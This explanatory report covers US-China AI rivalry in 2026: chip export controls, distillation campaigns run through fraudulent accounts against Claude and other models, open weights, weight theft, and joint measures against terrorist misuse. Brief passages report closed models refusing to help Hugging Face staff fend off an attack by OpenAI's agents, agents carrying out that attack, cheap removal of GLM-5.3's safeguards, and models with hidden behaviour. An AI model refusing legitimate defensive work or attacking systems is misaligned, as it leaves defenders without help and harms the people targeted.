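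Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but Beijing's behaviour supports part of the company's case. Chinese leaders would have little reason to stop their own companies from buying Nvidia's chips if they didn't think that dependence on Nvidia was a weakness.

Anthropic predicts the opposite effect on Huawei's exports. In its worse scenario for 2028, China can export Huawei's chips because American chips meet demand within China. Chhabra compares this with 5G networks, where he says Western suppliers filled the gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese companies could compete worldwide. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips Huawei can make. As long as Huawei produces only a few per cent of Nvidia's output, it can't supply all of China, so every American chip that China imports could free a Huawei chip for export. If Huawei could make as many chips as it liked, American sales to China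 would mostly take customers from it, as Nvidia argues.

The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking also applies more to bans on selling finished chips, which give Huawei a protected market, than to bans on selling chipmaking machines, which make it harder for Huawei to supply that market. Anthropic points out that China's state chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan began years before the controls, so Beijing was already spending heavily on independence. The controls therefore didn't start the effort, but they may still have strengthened it.

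The two sides also differ in their time horizons. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by about 2028. If it is right, a few years of advantage could outweigh the drawback of a stronger Huawei in 2036. People who expect slower change have more reason to worry about that drawback.

The cost in lost sales seems modest while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell to other buyers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. The fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though one month's prices could have moved for other reasons. The damage to goodwill may be larger, because Malaysia and Brazil now need American permission for purchases that American-owned companies in the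 same countries can make without it.

### Better algorithms and the value of chips

Chip controls would matter less if developers could get the same results with fewer chips. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, about what the best American models had scored that spring. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took about a sixteenth as much computation as training GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Distillation may account for some of Kimi's efficiency, but the comparison still shows that a developer can come within months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

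In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the dominant source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Both statements can be true if the relative importance of compute and algorithms has changed over time, but the second makes it harder to argue that compute alone keeps the United States ahead.

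On Kaplan's figures, the controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent a single training run. If the roughly 62,500 chips in the Supermicro case all reached one developer in one place and ran at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

Better algorithms can offset a shortage of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability was falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after about 13 months. If the developer's supply of chips also tripled each year (an invented figure), it would need about eight months. Both results assume that it learns every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does.

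Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to widen for the same reason. Its argument is strongest for discoveries that companies keep secret. Once a method is public, a developer with few chips can use it without repeating the experiments that failed.

The controls are thus more likely to limit how much research Chinese developers do and how many customers they serve than to stop them from training any particular model. Wang now thinks these limits matter. He used to expect China to win in the long run because it has more electricity, more researchers and a better plan for using AI across its economy. He changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute kept widening.

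### Bills in Congress

Rules that an administration writes can be withdrawn as quickly as the AI Diffusion Rule was. The November rule is provisional, and the Commerce Department will take comments on it until 19 January 2027. Some members of Congress want to put stricter controls into law. According to The Washington Sun, as of 3 December they were considering adding these controls to the annual defence bill, but were seeking President Trump's approval first.

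Earlier bills show what Congress could require. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a built-in way to check their location, which would help against smuggling but not against renting. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the defence bill it passed in December 2025.

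## How states obtain models built elsewhere

Export controls limit how many chips a state can buy, but not what it can learn from models trained elsewhere. A government or its companies can train on a foreign model's answers, download a model whose weights are public, or steal a developer's secrets.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Its own model, and chips to train and run it |
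| Open release | A complete model | Chips to run it |
| Theft of weights | A complete model that its developer meant to keep | A way in, and chips to run it |
| Theft of research secrets | Methods and designs | Chips, staff and time to repeat the work |

### Why a model's answers can teach another model

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one. In distillation, a developer adjusts the student model's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. If those answers show each step of a solution, the student learns to produce similar steps for similar problems.

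Distillation originally used the teacher model's whole list of probabilities for each next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that hosted models don't reveal that list, so developers now train on the written answers, which give the student model less to learn from. If the teacher gave three words chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, one answer would show only one of those words.

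Distillation mainly saves the cost of producing good training examples. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, points out that American developers pay companies billions of dollars to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. A model does this far more cheaply. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

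A teacher model's answers are much less useful for the later training stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to be the student's own, and Lambert says generating them takes most of the computing power. A teacher's examples can help a student that would otherwise never get a problem right, but Beren notes that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model less efficiently without such examples.

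### The campaigns against American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

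The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, a number a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical requests. Anthropic says it used technical records to trace activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

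Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. It said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work.

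Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. They say that DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the error is a reason for caution about the document, which gives few details of its evidence.

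The dispute over Kimi K3 is also about timing. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The public got Fable 5 in June, but even counting from the start of that month, Moonshot had less than seven weeks. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

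Xia's answer covers only Fable, but the agencies also list older Claude and GPT models that Moonshot could have used for months. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (CyberScoop, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already complained that the White House's claims lacked hard evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

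China says that its AI industry has progressed independently, but its officials have been less absolute in private. AsiaOne reports that when US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

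A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words. That is 7 to 20 times as many as his own team used at the same stage of training an open model, so it could have made a real difference. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Yet two months later DeepSeek released the most capable Chinese model that the US government had tested. The company that took least from Claude was therefore doing best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying Claude drives Chinese progress.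 (DeepSeek may have taken more from other American models.)

Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's ability. It remains valuable when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. Beren, whose company trains on other models' outputs, argues that a complete cut-off would not greatly hamper Chinese developers, because China has plenty of experts who could write training examples. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* likewise predicts that the setback would be temporary, and worst for independent developers such as Moonshot that lack a large parent company's data.

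Defences against distillation reportedly helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which provides a partial test of these predictions. If distillation hardly mattered, those defences should not have delayed a flagship model. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and the US government restricted rented computing in the same month, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. A delay of a few months would fit both Beren's view and a milder version of Washington's.

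### What developers and governments have tried

Companies close suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Google began hiding its models' step-by-step reasoning from users, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. The three agencies recommend that companies share what they know and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

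Altered answers would also reach some honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used for distillation, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers.

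Distillation generally isn't illegal, though it breaks American developers' terms of use. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw distillation campaigns, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against them. A law would be hard to enforce against engineers in Beijing, but it might deter American cloud companies and resellers. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully stop distillation while companies sell access to their best models. He thinks restricting chips would do far more. Anthropic sees the two measures as complementary, because large-scale distillation also requires chips.

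### Downloading open weights

Any government can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 without fraud, including governments that could never train such a model. American companies offer their strongest models only as hosted services, so the best open weights mostly spread from China to other countries, including the United States.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, which found that companies were using Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Each day, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid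 a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Rural American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. The chairs also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

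The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on American servers, and the chairs accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. China also cannot switch off a downloaded copy, although it could withhold the next version. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern, since a model may act in ways that ordinary tests miss, and companies can rename and adapt it until customers no longer know where it came from. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

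The chairs' finding about hacking matters more for the American lead. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) identifies the developer as Anthropic. House Committee on Homeland Security investigators add that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Mythos Preview had reached its first outside users in April, so the gap for this skill was five months. In July, scaling01 had forecast an eleven-month gap before Chinese models matched Mythos Preview overall.

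The chairs' main proposal is to build competitive American open-weight models. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two coding tests.

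American developers also learn from Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. This was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. If Moonshot learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have passed to Inkling through Kimi.

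An open American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but China could use it too. If Ergo's successors become good enough to replace Qwen at Airbnb, the Chinese army will also be able to download them. A government that wants both to win the market for open models and to deny China advanced abilities will have to decide how capable to let open American models become.

China may limit what other states can obtain by closing its own models. New licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The change is incomplete so far, since Moonshot and Z.ai both published the weights of leading models in 2026. If it continued, Iran or Russia would lose a free source of near-frontier models, while China would keep access to its own.

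### Stealing weights and research secrets

Somebody who steals a model's weights gets everything that training produced, including abilities the developer has not released, and can remove the safeguards. The thief needs a way into the developer's systems or the help of an employee, and has to get a very large file out unnoticed. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying them would take about two and a half days at 100 megabits a second, but more than eight months if the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit a second.

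When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began limiting outgoing network traffic and required a second person to approve access to model weights. It designed these protections to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. RAND judged that the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, was not yet achievable.

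Research secrets are easier to take, because a description of a training method may fit on one page or in an employee's memory. They may also have become more valuable. If better algorithms now drive most progress, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says, a rival with few chips gains a great deal from learning them early. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations came from developers with the most compute, which gives everyone else a reason to copy. Much of this copying is lawful, since companies can read published papers and hire each other's staff.

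In the best-known prosecution, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, rather than model weights, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Weights have also leaked without espionage. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

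In none of these cases is a state known to have stolen a frontier model. Such thefts may still have happened, because a skilled thief might leave no trace and a victim might keep quiet. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the UK's hardest simulated network suggests that AI could also make them easier.

A single theft would help for a limited time. On the day of the theft, the thief would have no lag and might have a model that the public could not yet use. A year later, the stolen model would be 12 months old. A state that stole one model every year and developed none of its own would be six months behind on average, which is close to where China already is by other means. Theft would therefore matter most for an unusually dangerous model, or just before a war.

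### Delay and denial

A state that loses one route may be able to use another. Suppose distillation keeps a country six months behind, while doing all the work itself would leave it 12 months behind. Blocking distillation would double its lag, but only if its spies could not steal the weights and nobody published a model of similar ability. As chip controls and defences against distillation improve, states gain more from theft, so developers' security becomes more important.

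Even combined, these measures are unlikely to keep a particular ability from a determined state permanently. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 5 × 10²³ in three years. A Chinese company could train it in under three weeks on the roughly 750 H100 chips that the November rule lets it rent in one place without a license. But the best American models should be far more capable by then, so even a state that is certain to get today's abilities eventually can remain behind.

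The value of that delay depends on the threat. In a military contest, a steady 12-month lag could keep mattering, even though the side that is behind eventually gains each ability. Against hacking, a delay helps only if defenders use it. They had five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to fix the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

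## Cooperation between rival states against non-state misuse

Chip controls and defences against distillation are meant to keep AI from China. The United States and China could also work together to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, who might attack either country.

### Why rivals might cooperate

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan argues that the United States and China should cooperate against non-state misuse because neither government can prevent it alone. Most of the world's best models come from these two countries. If only one country's developers refuse to help with weapons, an attacker can use the other's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

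Suppose strict safeguards cost each country 1 in lost sales and extra work, and protection from terrorists is worth 3 to each, but only if both countries are strict. Each then gains 2. A country that is strict alone loses 1, and if neither is strict, both get 0. Once one country is strict, the other has no reason to cheat, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. Each mainly needs to believe that the other will do its part. But if a lax country could also take customers worth 2.5 from a strict one, it would gain more by cheating than by cooperating, and an agreement would need a way to detect and punish cheating.

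Rival states share a stronger interest in preventing the release of a contagious disease than in preventing cyberattacks. A disease released in one country could reach its rival within days. But hackers can choose their targets, so a government may tolerate or even hire a gang that attacks only foreigners.

Scientists from both countries have endorsed the argument. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others signed a statement urging joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they warned that non-state actors with little skill could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year.

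### Nuclear material and Resolution 1540

Rivals have cooperated like this before. In 2018 the United States and China helped remove about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium from a research reactor in northern Nigeria, where officials feared a group such as Boko Haram might seize it. The uranium went back to China, which had supplied it.

The main legal model is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology for making them. A committee collects governments' reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it has no inspectors.

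| | Securing nuclear material | Resolution 1540 | Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | Money, some secrecy and sometimes weapons-grade fuel | The freedom to leave these materials unregulated at home | Some sales, and some secrecy or openness about its models |
| What others must verify | Quantities of uranium and plutonium | Laws and how well the state enforces them | How models behave, who can use them and where copies are |
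| Why states comply | Fear of theft, and help with the cost | A binding duty that leaves their own arsenals alone | Fear of attack, if they trust others to do their part |

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, credits the nuclear system's success to controls on materials, laws that made governments responsible for companies and people on their territory, and the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He doubts that the controls on materials can be applied to AI, because so many people already have the technology. Stealing a model also leaves no shortfall in an inventory, as stealing uranium does, because the thief can take a copy. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, adds that laboratories and computers are harder to spot than nuclear plants, and that governments have never agreed on a way to verify the treaty banning biological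 weapons.

Resolution 1540 already applies to some misuse of AI. It requires states to outlaw helping terrorists make biological weapons, including help from a chatbot. It also covers technology on national control lists that could be used to make such weapons, so a country that listed model weights could arguably bring some of them within the resolution's scope. The United States had a category for weights until its November 2026 chip rule abolished it. But the resolution doesn't cover conventional bombs, fraud or most hacking, so it doesn't apply to most known cases of AI misuse.

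### The Tsinghua study

In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*. Its six essays, written in Chinese by Lu Chuanying, Xiao Qian and colleagues, cover subjects including terrorists' use of language models, domestic rules, and whether China and the United States can contain the danger.

The study grew out of separate discussions that CISS held in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva. CISS and Brookings have run unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials may later adopt.

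Two of the six authors, Zheng and Qi Haotian, also contributed English essays with the same titles to the Brookings collection. Zheng describes several ways AI can lead to harm: hacking, biological design, manipulating information and selecting targets for autonomous weapons. Qi argues that the greatest danger comes from a combination of factors. A biological design tool, for example, is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and people share practical skills online. His view fits the evidence that an attacker has to succeed at every step, and it means that governments can reduce the danger without changing or restricting the AI model.

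Qi wants to start with small measures that don't require agreement on political values. Both countries could adopt similar safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, let their regulators and researchers exchange technical information, and rehearse crises in unofficial talks. Zheng wants them to agree to forbid some uses and then take the agreement to the United Nations.

Qi and Zheng both oppose a broad effort to stop AI from spreading. Qi fears that it would hold back poorer countries, and Zheng warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes". These concerns are reasonable, and they also match Beijing's interest in weaker American export controls. But an open-weight model spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so governments can't restrict the most dangerous releases without limiting the spread of AI to some degree.

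### China's official position

Since at least October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government has urged countries to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. In the same document, it objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology.

At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping repeated to President Trump that the two countries should "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and draw on each other's strengths rather than "guard against each other", according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

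Beijing objects to coalitions like the one Amodei proposes, which would deny chips to adversaries. In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

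### Five proposed measures

The measures under discussion need different amounts of trust.

| Measure | Trust needed between governments | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts | Little | The United States and China have agreed to a channel, but not publicly explained how it will work |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little | Many suppliers have screened voluntarily for years |
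| Shared incident reports | Some for warnings, much for details about suspects | The US–China channel is meant to carry warnings |
| Common tests before release | Some for methods, much for access to models | The two governments plan to exchange methods |
| Rules for open-weight release | Much | No US–China agreement |

An emergency contact is useful because attackers can disguise where they are. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. A quick call could stop the victim from retaliating against the wrong government, but only if the other side answers and the victim believes what it hears. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

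Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Governments can require this without trusting one another, and it works whichever AI model an attacker has used. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 screen their orders and say they represent about 80 per cent of world capacity. An attacker can look for a supplier outside the group, so the remaining companies matter more than their share of capacity alone would imply. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy.

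Governments can warn each other that a model has helped with an attack without revealing much. Chan also wants them to share users' questions, the models' answers and the likely identities of suspects, which is harder because these details could reveal how a company detects misuse. If a suspected criminal turned out to be working for Beijing, Washington would also have told Beijing that the suspect had been detected.

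Governments can exchange testing methods without handing over a model, though the most useful tests of weapons knowledge are sensitive. They may also find it difficult to agree on what models should refuse. The head of Hugging Face told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Overly broad common rules would have left them without that option.

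Cheating on an agreement to limit open-weight releases would be easy to detect, because the releases are public. But nobody can reverse a release, so a country that held back its own models could not undo the damage if the other country broke the agreement. Chinese developers would also give up more by holding back, since the best open-weight models are theirs.

### Talks in 2026 and the Manchester Compact

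The United States and China first discussed AI formally in Geneva in May 2024, without a substantive result, according to Zheng. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing* were unsure how promising these were.

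Progress was faster that autumn. In September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At their summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither announcement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

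Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Afterwards he said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement might prevent an accidental war, but it does not restrict terrorists' access to AI.

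Trump still opposes binding international rules. He told the UN in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

This will be an obstacle for Britain too. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, unlike Amodei's coalition or China's new organisation. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so Washington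 could weaken the text or ignore it.

At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then develop ways to verify one another's promises. The ban would add little, because international law already prohibits biological weapons. Verification would add much more, but governments have failed to agree on it for biological weapons in general.

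### Whether an American lead would help

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A leading country has more influence, can negotiate better terms, and can accept restrictions more easily than one in a close race.

The opposing argument is that Beijing will reject safety rules it sees as a way to keep China behind, and that a wider American lead, maintained by chip controls, would strengthen that suspicion. Qi and Zheng both want cooperation that doesn't limit legitimate development. O'Hanlon doubts that technical measures will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other, and urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement.

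The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when each could already devastate the other. But in the 1990s a much weaker Russia, which needed money, let the United States pay to help secure its nuclear material.

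The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The new American limits on rented computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the talks went ahead. China had also agreed to the incident channel while its models were several months behind. But these commitments required Beijing to give up almost nothing, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept more demanding ones.

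Rules on open weights would require a large sacrifice. In the earlier example, strict safeguards reduced each country's payoff by 1 and brought protection worth 3. If export controls left open release as Chinese developers' best way to compete, giving it up might reduce China's payoff by 4. China would then lose 1 by cooperating, even if it trusted the United States completely. The United States would have to offer something worth more than 1 in return.

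A lead in AI would give Washington more to offer, such as early warning of software flaws that only American models could find. However, Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and Anthropic wants those controls tightened. The United States can't offer access to chips as an incentive if it has ruled out ever granting that access.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that the leader will want an agreement. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as protection may have less interest in negotiating, even if Beijing becomes more willing.
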